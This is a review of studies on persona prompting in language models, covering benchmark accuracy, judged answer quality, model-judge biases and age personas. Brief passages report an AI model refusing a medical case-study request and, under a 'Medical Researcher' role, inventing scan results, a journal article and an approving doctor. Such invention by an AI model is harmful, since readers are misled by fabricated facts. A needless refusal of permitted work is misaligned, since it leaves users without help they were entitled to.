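Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, used a two-stage method. They first wrote a message that gave ChatGPT a role suited to the task. For arithmetic, the message began "From now on, you are an excellent math teacher" and cast the user as one of the students. They sampled several replies and kept the one that seemed most immersed in the role. In that reply, ChatGPT promised clear explanations and invited the student to explore mathematics with it. In the second stage, they put the message and this reply before every question, as earlier turns in the same conversation.

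They compared this with the question alone and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step", a standard way to make a model write out its working. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the twelve benchmarks, and its second column shows whether the model wrote out its working when given the question alone.

| Benchmark | Working unprompted | Question alone | Step by step | Persona |
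|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | yes | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| GSM8K | yes | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| AddSub | yes | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 |
| AQuA | yes | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SingleEq | yes | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| SVAMP | yes | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | yes | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| StrategyQA | yes | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Date Understanding | yes | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| Last Letter | no | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
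| Coin Flip | no | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Shuffled Objects | no | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

The first six benchmarks are arithmetic word problems. In Last Letter, the model must join the last letters of four words, and in Shuffled Objects, it must work out who holds what after a series of swaps. The persona prompt scored higher than the question alone on ten benchmarks and higher than the step-by-step prompt on nine. Gains on open models were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) rose from 53.9% to 58.9%, and Vicuna (33 billion) rose from 42.9% to 44.9%.

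Kong and colleagues think that the persona implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning, and the table supports this. The persona added 41 points on average on the three benchmarks where ChatGPT did not write out its working unprompted, and about 3 on the other nine. But this does not explain the gains of 10.3 points on AQuA and 8.5 on SVAMP, where the model already showed its working. Kong and colleagues suggest that the persona also improves the working, and they give examples. In one, ChatGPT adds the packets of gum to the packets of sweets when the question asks only about the sweets, but it leaves out the gum when given the teacher persona. They did not measure answer length or how often the steps were sound, so this part of their explanation rests on a few cases.

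### How much of the gain needs a mathematician

Kong and colleagues also gave ChatGPT other roles on AQuA, which has 254 algebra problems with five options each, and on SVAMP.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
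| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths rookie | 45.3 | 72.9 |

On AQuA, the mathematician answered only one more question correctly than either the police officer or the farmer. The four unrelated professions averaged 4.4 points above no persona on AQuA and 4.9 on SVAMP, about half the teacher's gain. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something the roles share, such as the opening exchange in which the model agrees to help. The teacher still did best on both sets, perhaps because teachers know mathematics, or because they explain it, which leads the model to write more steps. The descriptions of the two weakest roles told the model that it makes mistakes, so those prompts tested whether it followed instructions as much as what it knew.

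The wording around the role mattered about as much as the role itself. The prompt "you are a math teacher" alone scored 57.1% on AQuA, 3.6 points (nine questions) higher than no persona. Adding that the teacher is excellent and always correct raised the score to 60.2%. Also including ChatGPT's reply raised it to 61.4% with one length of reply and 63.8% with another.

Kong and colleagues checked whether longer prompts were responsible for the improvement. On Last Letter, the teacher's message alone scored 60.8%, and the full method scored 84.2%. When they replaced ChatGPT's in-character reply with longer but generic offers of help, the score was between 69.4% and 75.6%, so prompt length alone can't explain the result. But the in-character reply also repeated the task, "creating new words by concatenating the last letters of several words", and the generic ones did not. The control therefore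 can't show whether the persona or the repeated task description raised the score, and it doesn't account for the length of the answers.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues used voting: they sampled ten answers per question and took the most common one. With the step-by-step prompt, voting raised the score from 53.9% to 65.0% on AQuA and from 53.2% to 88.6% on Last Letter. With the persona, it raised the scores from 63.8% to 68.1% and from 84.2% to 92.0%. The persona's lead shrank from 9.9 points to 3.1 on AQuA and from 31.0 to 3.4 on Last Letter. On most of these problems, ChatGPT could already reach the right answer when it wrote out its working, and the persona made it do so more consistently. Without either prompt, voting helped much less on Last Letter, and the score reached only 38.2%.

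These gains probably did not come from misreading the model's answers. For each question, Kong and colleagues gave the model its full response again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the model completed the sentence. This method works for responses in any format.

### Choosing between two answers

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, ran the same twelve benchmarks on GPT-4, a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For each question, they had the model name a suitable occupation and then answer with the prompt "You are a [occupation]".

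With the persona, GPT-4's score on Last Letter rose from 19.80% to 92.80%, while Llama 3's fell from 86.40% to 86.07%. One would expect this if, without it, GPT-4 had been answering at once and Llama 3 had already been spelling out the letters, though Kim and colleagues did not check. The persona lowered Llama 3's score on seven of the twelve benchmarks.

A persona can change many individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. In one comparison on AQuA, the persona corrected 15.75% of the answers and turned 13.78% from right to wrong, a net gain of five questions out of 254. On Coin Flip, it corrected 4% and turned 18% from right to wrong. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that a persona can distract a model, as when the role of civil engineer misled a model on a mathematics problem set on a building site. But some of these changes may be due to chance, because Kim and colleagues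 did not check how much two runs without a persona would differ.

On AQuA, GPT-3.5 scored 65.75% with a persona and 65.35% with a plain instruction to "solve the given math question and come up with a correct answer", a difference of one question. Both scores are about three points above the average without either, which suggests that for this model almost any sentence setting up the task would have worked as well.

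The model answers some questions correctly only with a persona and others only without one, so Kim and colleagues built Jekyll & Hyde, a system that uses both prompts. The model answers each question both ways and then judges which answer is better. Models often favour whichever answer comes first, so it judges the pair in both orders and repeats this up to five times until the verdicts agree.

With GPT-4, this system scored 9.98 points higher on average than the model without a persona. Last Letter alone accounts for 6.1 of those points. The average gain over GPT-4 using a persona throughout was about 1.5 points. The judging prompt also has the model solve the problem before comparing the answers, so the system makes a third attempt at each question. A fair control would have the same judge choose between two answers given without a persona.

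Kim and colleagues came closer to such a control by taking a vote over several of the model's answers. Voting removed the persona's advantage for Llama 3 on AQuA. With single answers, Llama 3 scored 52.23% with the persona and 47.38% without it. With voting, it scored 59.06% with the persona and 60.63% without it, although the persona condition used three votes and the other used five. Voting without a persona also beat Jekyll & Hyde by more than six points. The order was reversed for GPT-4, which scored 70.87% with voting and no persona, 73.23% with voting and a persona, and 76.90% with Jekyll & Hyde.

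A judge that always picked the right answer when either response contained it would have scored 81.10% with GPT-4 and 74.41% with GPT-3.5. The actual judge scored 77.56% and 64.17% in the matching runs. GPT-3.5 often produced the right answer in one of its two responses but failed to select it.

### Twenty models and a gain of 44 points

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain over a step-by-step prompt, 44 points, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and fifteen open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their seven benchmarks cover arithmetic, common sense and reading comprehension.

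The prompt told the model that it was an expert in a role and should use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". The eight fixed roles included mathematician, physician and literacy specialist. Khan and colleagues asked each open model a hundred times which roles suited a benchmark, then tested it with the two it named most often. They tested the three smaller OpenAI models with all eight. In a second version, each model invented its own role, such as "mathematics educator". They put the role before the question, after it, or split around it.

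| Model | Benchmark | Question alone | Step by step | Best fixed role | Own role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12b | AQuA | 20.87 | 23.23 | 67.32 | 58.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AQuA | 67.32 | 69.29 | 78.74 | 73.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | AQuA | 74.41 | 76.38 | 70.87 | same role |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 88.63 | 89.08 | 88.48 | same role |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenBookQA | 79.40 | 87.20 | 94.40 | 93.00 |
| Phi4-14b | OpenBookQA | 73.20 | 64.60 | 40.00 | 61.20 |
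| Gemma3-12b | OpenBookQA | 85.39 | 32.80 | 51.40 | 49.00 |

Gemma's 44-point gain on AQuA is far from typical. On GSM8K, the largest arithmetic set at 1,319 problems, the best fixed role beat the better of the two baselines by an average of 0.7 points across the twenty models. The largest gain on that set was 4.1 points, and four of the five OpenAI models scored below the better baseline.

### Reading the answer off the page

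AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. When given only the question, Gemma3-12b scored 20.87% on AQuA but 86.20% on GSM8K. Khan and colleagues also tested the models on competition problems and specified the answer format. Gemma solved 86.10% of the algebra problems in that set without a persona and 86.60% with the best one, while on number theory the persona lowered its score from 65.74% to 58.33%. Since Gemma could solve most of the competition algebra problems, its near-chance score on AQuA does not mean it can't do algebra.

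The program that extracted the answers is a more likely cause. Khan and colleagues say that it looks for a cue such as "The answer is", but they also summarize its procedure as taking the earliest text that fits the expected format, which on AQuA is a capital letter from A to E. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model's solution to an AQuA problem opens with "A classic problem!" and ends with option D. A program that took the first fitting letter would record A. Such a rule can misread responses that discuss the options, name a variable B or begin with "A", so a prompt that changes how responses begin would change the score.

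Other results also look like reading errors. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered Gemma's score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 85.39% to 32.80%. It is hard to see how step-by-step reasoning could cause so large a drop. Prompted as a polymath, Phi4 scored 6.80% on the same set when the role came before the question and 52.60% when the role was split around it. (The second figure is higher than the 40.00% that Khan and colleagues list as Phi4's best.) Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 6.80% suggests that the program often found no answer or took the wrong letter.

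The position of the role had a similarly large effect on Gemma's AQuA score. When prompted as a mathematics educator, Gemma scored 58.66% with the role after the question, 50.79% with the role before it, and 23.23% with the role split. All three prompts assign the same expertise, so expertise can't explain the 35-point difference between the highest and lowest scores.

A bare request for working does not explain the 44-point gain that Khan and colleagues found, since the step-by-step baseline scored only 23.23%, although their persona prompt also asks for the thinking to come before the answer. Choosing the best role afterwards explains only part of the gain, because Gemma's six fixed-role prompts still averaged 57.0%, about 34 points above the better baseline. Longer reasoning, a changed answer format and the rule for reading answers could each have contributed to that remaining gap. The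 format and the rule seem the more likely causes, but this is conjecture, because Khan and colleagues did not report answer lengths or separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. Sending each response back to the model for a final letter, as Kong and colleagues did, would probably show whether the format and the rule were responsible.

### The best of twenty-four prompts

For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues compare the best of six fixed-role prompts, which differ in role and position, with two baselines, each tried in only one version. They report that the best persona prompt beat the stronger baseline in about two-thirds of cases. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by independent chance, a persona prompt would score highest 75% of the time. Persona prompts resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but winning two-thirds of the time is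 still weak evidence that they help.

The full results for the smaller OpenAI models show how much the choice of prompt matters. Each model was tested on AQuA with 24 prompts, which combined eight roles with three positions.

| Model | Question alone | Step by step | Average of 24 | Best of 24 | Mathematician, average of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.07 | 85.04 | 81.5 | 86.22 | 79.9 |
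| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.98 | 71.65 | 66.9 | 77.95 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.32 | 69.29 | 73.4 | 78.74 | 66.0 |

GPT-4.1-nano is counted as gaining two points, but only one of its 24 prompts, which cast it as a physician, scored higher than the question alone. The average prompt scored nine points below the question alone. GPT-4o-mini did improve, with its average persona scoring four points above the better baseline, but choosing the best prompt more than doubled that gain.

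Matching the persona's expertise to the problem did not help either. On all three models, the mathematician scored below the average role on these algebra problems and at least five points below the literacy specialist. Khan and colleagues still conclude that mathematicians are best for arithmetic, partly because they count how often each role beat the baselines. Most of the open models had picked the mathematician for arithmetic, so it had more chances to beat them.

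Khan and colleagues also tried poet, comedian and politician roles on six models. These roles usually lowered scores, which they take as evidence that the role must fit the task. But on AQuA, the politician role scored slightly higher than the best expert role on both OpenAI models tested, with 79.53% against 78.74% on GPT-4o-mini. The poet role lowered GPT-4o-mini's score to 20.08% and Gemma2-9b's to 3.94%. Scores this low may mean that the models answered in verse and the scoring program could not find the option they chose.

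### Experts, amateurs and models that already reason

To test whether the request for step-by-step thinking caused the gains, Khan and colleagues removed it from the persona prompt on the same six models. On AQuA, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.92%, 12.6 points higher than with the question alone, while two of the six models lost about a point. GPT-4o-mini's gain therefore did not depend on the step-by-step wording, though the persona may have led it to write more working unasked. On TriviaQA, where models answer general-knowledge questions without options, all six improved, by two points on average. This gain is more believable than Gemma's because there are no option letters to misread. But the comparison favors the personas, because Khan and colleagues had picked the role and position for each model by their scores on the same benchmark.

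That choice also affects their test of the word "expert". When they replaced it with "amateur" on three benchmarks, scores fell in all eighteen comparisons, by 4.5% on average. They conclude that explicit expertise guides the model towards better reasoning. However, replacing "expert" with "top", which means much the same, also lowered the score in sixteen of the eighteen, by 2.6% on average. A prompt picked for its high score is likely to score lower after any change. It is fairer to compare "amateur" with "top", since neither was picked this way. "Amateur" scored lower in all eighteen comparisons, so the models did respond to its meaning, but the difference was only about 2%.

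All of these experiments used models that answer directly unless something in the prompt or their training leads them to write out steps. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before every answer. Khan and colleagues say their findings indicate that personas remain useful as a cheap alternative to such models, but they did not test any and list a persona's effect on them as an open question. If Kong and colleagues are right that a persona mainly triggers step-by-step reasoning, it should do little for a model that always reasons first. Kassis's result on Gemini 3.8 Flash fits that prediction. The model could reason before answering, and a one-sentence expert persona barely changed its score.

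## Expert personas in writing, advice and other open-ended work

Most requests to a chat model, such as writing a business email or advising someone with chest pain, have many good answers, so researchers usually have a second model, called a model judge, score the responses. A gain from a persona is then harder to interpret than a gain on an exam, because the response may contain better advice, suit a specialist reader better, or only have the length and polish that judges tend to favour.

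### Exam accuracy and judged quality in the same models

Hu, Rostami and Thomason measured exam accuracy and judged quality in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested four chat models and two models trained to reason at length by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. Five of the six had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Eight of their twelve personas were experts matched to the categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The categories are writing, role-play, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information from a text, science and the humanities. The other four personas were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", to a description of about 150 tokens. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored the MT-Bench answers from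 1 to 10.

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the "base model" is the same chat or reasoning model without a persona. None of the six models is a base model in the usual sense.

On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, the longest personas raised scores in five of the eight categories. Extraction rose by 0.65 points, science by 0.60 and reasoning by 0.40, and writing and role-play also improved. Coding fell by 0.65, the humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10. These headline figures appear to be for Qwen2.5 7B alone, since its MMLU baseline in the full results is 71.7% and every other model's is lower.

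Hu and colleagues explain the split by the stage of training that produced each ability. A model learns facts and basic logic in pretraining, then tone, format and the refusal of harmful requests in post-training. In their view, a persona prompt strengthens what the model learned in post-training and interferes with recall from pretraining. In one of their examples, Qwen was asked to draft an email to a supervisor requesting feedback on a report. With the writing persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and the judge's score rose from 7 to 9.

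### Recall against trained behaviour

The full results fit this explanation less well. The table shows how three of the chat models scored without a persona and with the matching persona. The MMLU column gives percentages, and the other columns give a judge's scores.

| Model | Writing | Role-play | Extraction | Science | Coding | All MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.20 → 7.30 | 7.55 → 7.65 | 6.15 → 6.35 | 7.95 → 8.55 | 7.40 → 6.75 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 71.7 → 69.0 |
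| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.35 → 7.20 | 6.67 → 7.75 | 5.55 → 7.20 | 8.28 → 8.75 | 8.30 → 7.15 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 68.4 → 46.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.05 → 7.45 | 8.60 → 7.05 | 8.98 → 6.25 | 9.05 → 8.10 | 9.00 → 7.35 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 59.8 → 58.4 |

Mistral's scores fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play, where a persona should help most. Its MMLU score, which a persona should have lowered, hardly changed. Qwen gained only 0.10 points each in writing and role-play. With ten questions per category, the error margins are often about half a point, so gains that small could easily be chance. Qwen's extraction gain is also 0.20 in the table but 0.65 in the headline figure.

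The MMLU losses are not clearly losses of recall either. Qwen scored exactly the same on science with the science expert persona, and on the humanities with the humanities scholar persona, as it did with no persona. The whole loss came from the social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects, where Hu and colleagues had no matching expert and used the helpful assistant persona instead.

On Llama, that same persona lowered the social science score from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but the miscellaneous score only from 74.2% to 68.0%. There is no obvious reason why a helpful assistant persona would remove the model's knowledge of social science but leave most of its other knowledge. The scoring took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so a prompt that made one letter more probable on every question would ruin the score even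 if the model's knowledge were intact. A fault in that run is also possible.

The explanation also leaves room to choose which tasks count as recall. Hu and colleagues list logical reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining, but they attribute the gain in MT-Bench's reasoning category to better formatting. They treat science answers as depending on structure and humanities answers as depending on memory, although both need facts. They sorted the categories after seeing the scores, so the sorting can't count as a successful prediction.

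Their best evidence concerns safety. The long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on 79 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The bare label "You are a safety monitor" produced about half of that gain. But the long version includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so much of the gain may come from the model following that instruction. The safety tests also contained only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the persona made the model refuse harmless ones.

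Hu and colleagues then built a system, PRISM, that learns when a persona helps. The model writes questions, answers each with and without a persona, and judges which answer is better. Further training teaches a small add-on to reproduce the winning persona answers without the persona prompt, and a gate to decide when to use the add-on. On Qwen, the gate used it for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of safety prompts. PRISM raised the three chat models' overall scores by 1.6 to 2.8 points. So the effect of a persona does seem to depend on the task in a way that a model can partly learn, even if the division between pretraining and post-training doesn't explain it.

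### Why any persona helped the reasoning models

On the reasoning-distilled models, all twelve personas raised the average score in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not their expertise matched the task. For example, the distilled Llama model scored 5.35 on reasoning without a persona, 6.35 with the logical reasoner persona and 6.24 on average across all the personas.

Hu and colleagues point out that these models learned mostly from long chains of reasoning, code and science problems. They suggest that any long, structured text at the start of a prompt triggers the kind of reasoning the models learned from this material, in which case the persona's identity hardly matters. They did not test this by replacing the persona with neutral text of the same length. A model trained on such material should also benefit in mathematics, but the mathematician persona left the distilled Llama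 model's score almost unchanged and lowered the distilled Qwen model's from 8.25 to 7.55.

Chance may also have contributed. Every persona in a category was compared with the same baseline answers to the same ten questions, so a baseline that was low by chance would make all twelve personas look helpful. For coding, the error margin on that baseline was more than a point in both models. Over the whole of MT-Bench, the matching personas raised one model's average from 6.51 to 6.73 and lowered the other's from 6.78 to 6.73.

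### Tasks from real conversations

MT-Bench is a set of test questions, and few users write 150-token personas. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead started from logs of real conversations in which a user had given a model a role and a substantial task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role, such as "as a data scientist", and had a simulated user continue each conversation, usually for three to five turns. This produced about 1,340 pairs of conversations for each of eight models.

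Both versions included the same one to three extra instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. An answer passed only if it followed all of them. For the other measures, Qwen3.5-397B wrote a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions from the version without the role, then applied it to both answers. Each answer scored 1 + 4r, where r is the share of the checklist it satisfied, so scores ranged from 1 to 5. Expert depth covers things like trade-offs, priorities and edge cases. Completeness is whether a plan, program or document has all its necessary parts and is ready to use.

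| Model | Instructions obeyed, no persona | Instructions obeyed, persona | Change in expert depth | Change in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
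| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |

The persona lowered the share of answers that obeyed their instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. A program checked the answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop. Compliance fell most for instructions that apply throughout an answer, such as forbidden words and length limits, and less for titles and section labels. In one case, a user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern) to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, with no commas in the response. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern and passed. As an analyst, it added an explanation that contained four commas and noted that the pattern had none, as requested.

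This result is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' account, because following instructions is a central aim of post-training and they list format-following among the behaviours that personas consistently help. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the loss. Seven models played fictional characters such as HAL 9000 in conversations of more than a hundred rounds, and in most rounds they followed precise instructions less accurately than they did with no persona. Playing a fictional character is more distracting than playing a "data scientist", though, so the size of the effect may be different for expert personas.

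Ji and colleagues say in their abstract that the persona improved expert depth across eight models. The gains were large in the Qwen family, moderate in GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and too small to be statistically significant in Llama. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gain. Its depth score fell by 0.22% of the five-point scale, or about a hundredth of a point, and its answers became less complete.

Without a persona, Sonnet and Qwen3.5-397B had almost the same depth scores (3.26 and 3.24), but Qwen gained nearly a full point with one. A high starting score therefore doesn't explain Sonnet's result, and the models seem to differ in how they respond to a role.

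### Engagement and invention

Some of the gain in depth may come from personas making a model more willing to do the task. One user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a persona, the model refused and offered to write a modified version, so it scored 1.0 for depth, the minimum, and 5.0 for avoiding unsupported claims. With the role "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study and scored 5.0 for depth, but it made up scan results, a journal article and a hospital doctor who approved the document. Much of the added detail was fiction, so the role did not make the model more knowledgeable here. Ji and colleagues do not report how often refusals affected the scores.

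Such inventions were not common enough to move the average score for avoiding unsupported claims by more than about an eighth of a point in any model. In side-by-side comparisons on this measure, however, the judge favoured the persona's answer only 22% to 36% of the time across the six models with results. Ji and colleagues also examined 321 responses in which Qwen3.5-397B, with a persona, made unsupported claims. About a third of these failures involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, organisations or other entities. The judge did not look anything up, so some of these claims may be true.

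### Thirty-eight expert roles

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions to suit 38 expert roles in six fields. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a generic expert label such as "You are an expert economist", and with a longer role prompt selected from a library of 38 in two different ways. In the first, a search program picked the role whose description was most similar to the question. In the second, Gemini Flash chose from the search program's shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The overall score includes relevance and whether time-sensitive information was correct.

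| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by search | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by Gemini | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The expert prompts increased depth but reduced clarity, so the overall scores are nearly equal. None of the prompts improved accuracy. Whether the role helped therefore depends on how much a reader values depth over clarity. Xiao and colleagues wrote the roles to encourage professional terminology and a specialist's framing, which partly explains the increase in depth.

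In medicine, responses written with the role Gemini chose scored 4.46 overall, compared with 4.39 for responses with no role. In psychology the scores were 4.45 and 4.39, but only the medical difference had strong statistical support. Responses with no role scored best overall in finance, law, science and technology. They were also the clearest in all six fields, though roles consistently added depth.

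Xiao and colleagues think that the kind of question matters more than the field. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, Gemini's chosen role scored 4.40 and no role scored 4.38. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates reduces inflation, the chosen role scored 4.32 and no role scored 4.44. They suggest that medicine and psychology benefit from a role because people mostly want advice there, while the other fields call for more explanation. But three-quarters of all questions asked for advice, so the four fields where no role did best probably contained many advice questions too. Comparing the two kinds of question within each field would separate the effect of the question type from the effect of the field.

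### What model judges reward

A judge may prefer expert answers because of superficial features, such as length or attractive formatting. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such features change a model judge's verdict. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had a model rewrite them, adding a feature to the worse answer and reducing it in the better one. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong after this rewriting, for three general-purpose models used as judges.

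| Judge | Length | Formatting | Citations | Specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 |

Citations and specific detail, the features most typical of an expert's answer, misled these judges less often than length and formatting did. This gives slightly more reason to trust findings about expert depth. But expert personas also make answers longer and often more structured, which could inflate their scores. Zhou and colleagues did not test the judges used in the persona experiments, and newer judges may be more robust.

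Hu and colleagues encountered this problem while building PRISM, when they first had each model rate its own answers one at a time. Mistral gave higher ratings to its answers as a mathematician on 68 of 100 questions, but the outside judge scored that persona almost three points lower in mathematics than no persona. In one MT-Bench answer, the mathematician got the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice wrong, while Mistral without a persona gave the correct answer, 35/36. The researchers concluded that Mistral was giving high ratings to long, step-by-step answers whether or not the mathematics was right. They switched to comparing answers side by side, and counted a win for the persona only if the judge chose its answer whichever answer came first.

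Using human judges would not remove the problem entirely. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models favour long answers more than people do, but that fake references and rich formatting influence both. Fake references may well impress someone who can't check them.

### How much of the depth is length

Xiao and colleagues found that longer role prompts produced substantially longer answers, but they did not adjust their scores for length. Ji and colleagues made this adjustment for the four Qwen models, where the persona lengthened answers most. Across all pairs of answers, the persona raised expert depth by 0.97 points. The gain was 0.46 among pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about a fifth, and 0.36 in a regression that adjusted for length. With the same two methods, the gain in completeness fell from 0.69 to 0.23 and 0.21.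 Controlling for length therefore removed more than half of each gain, but the remaining gains were statistically significant, so length does not explain the whole effect.

Adjusting for length can remove too much. If a data scientist's answer is longer because it covers a danger the plain answer missed, the extra length is part of the improvement. Ji and colleagues therefore treat length as one of the ways a persona works. The full gain is the improvement a user receives, and the adjusted gain estimates how much would remain if both answers were equally long. The small drop in the score for avoiding unsupported claims disappeared after adjustment, which suggests that longer answers had more room for such claims. The failures to follow instructions remained, even though extra text caused the one in the salary example.

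Ji and colleagues also had three other models score 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B, because the main judge was the same model and had scored its own answers. The persona raised depth scores by 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge and 0.28 with GPT-5.4, close to the original judge's 0.35 on these pairs, but by only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. It raised completeness scores by about half a point or slightly more with all four judges. Correctness scores rose slightly with two judges and fell slightly with the other two.

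Three people scored 100 pairs of answers without knowing which came from a persona, and their ratings for depth and completeness closely matched the main judge's. Because they used the same checklists, their agreement is good evidence that the judge applied the checklists as people would. It doesn't show that the advice was good, since an answer can meet every checklist item on trade-offs and edge cases and still give poor advice.

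### New ability or a different reading of the request

The most impressive example from Ji and colleagues is a request for Python code, with explanations, to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without the persona, the model described a generic prediction method. With the phrase "as a data scientist", it also addressed the rarity of sepsis cases in the data and how to explain individual predictions to clinicians. It warned that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The answer's depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

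The warning about fluids improves the answer's content, not just its style, but one answer from each prompt can't show that the model needed the persona to produce it. A clinician would also be more likely than a data scientist to know to give that warning. The persona may have helped mainly by implying that the user wanted a thorough, professional answer.

That interpretation fits much of the other evidence. A request for an analyst's or a doctor's answer implies something about the intended reader and the expected level of detail, which would make answers deeper and less clear without making them more accurate. Ji and colleagues similarly describe the effect as a change in how the model carries out the task, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that roles mainly reshape answers and do not broadly improve capability. A change in style alone would explain less of the evidence, since some of the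 gain in depth remained when answers were the same length, and human raters recognised it too.

A plain request could convey the same expectations as an expert persona. For the sepsis task, the baseline prompt would ask for an answer suited to practising specialists, with the main trade-offs, exceptions and dangers, without mentioning a role. If it produced equally deep answers, the persona would be only a convenient shorthand for those instructions. None of the three studies of expert personas made this comparison.

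## Personas that should know less than the model

Some personas should make answers worse. A four-year-old should not be able to explain inflation, and Charles Darwin should not know about DNA. When a model playing such a character answers wrongly, it may lack the knowledge, or the same weights may give the right answer under another prompt.

A bare persona prompt changes only the input, so it should be able to lower a model's score without removing any knowledge, but not to supply knowledge the model lacks. The results for education-level personas fit this pattern. Scores rose with the persona's level of schooling up to a point, but the graduate persona did not raise them further.

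### Children at a slot machine

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had the open chat model Vicuna-13B play a two-armed bandit game as people aged 2, 4, 7, 13 and 20. In this game, the player chooses between two slot machines ten times and can learn which one pays more on average only by trying them. The prompt listed all earlier choices and payouts, and the model played about 12,000 games at each age.

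Older personas won more, up to the age of 20. Between 20 and 60, age made no significant difference. To see how the strategies differed, Salewski and colleagues fitted this model to the choices:

P(choose machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂RU)

V is the difference between the machines' estimated payouts, RU is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. A high β₁ means the player exploits the machine that looks better, and a high β₂ means the player explores the less familiar one. Up to age 20, β₁ rose with the persona's age and β₂ fell. Psychologists have found a similar shift in real children.

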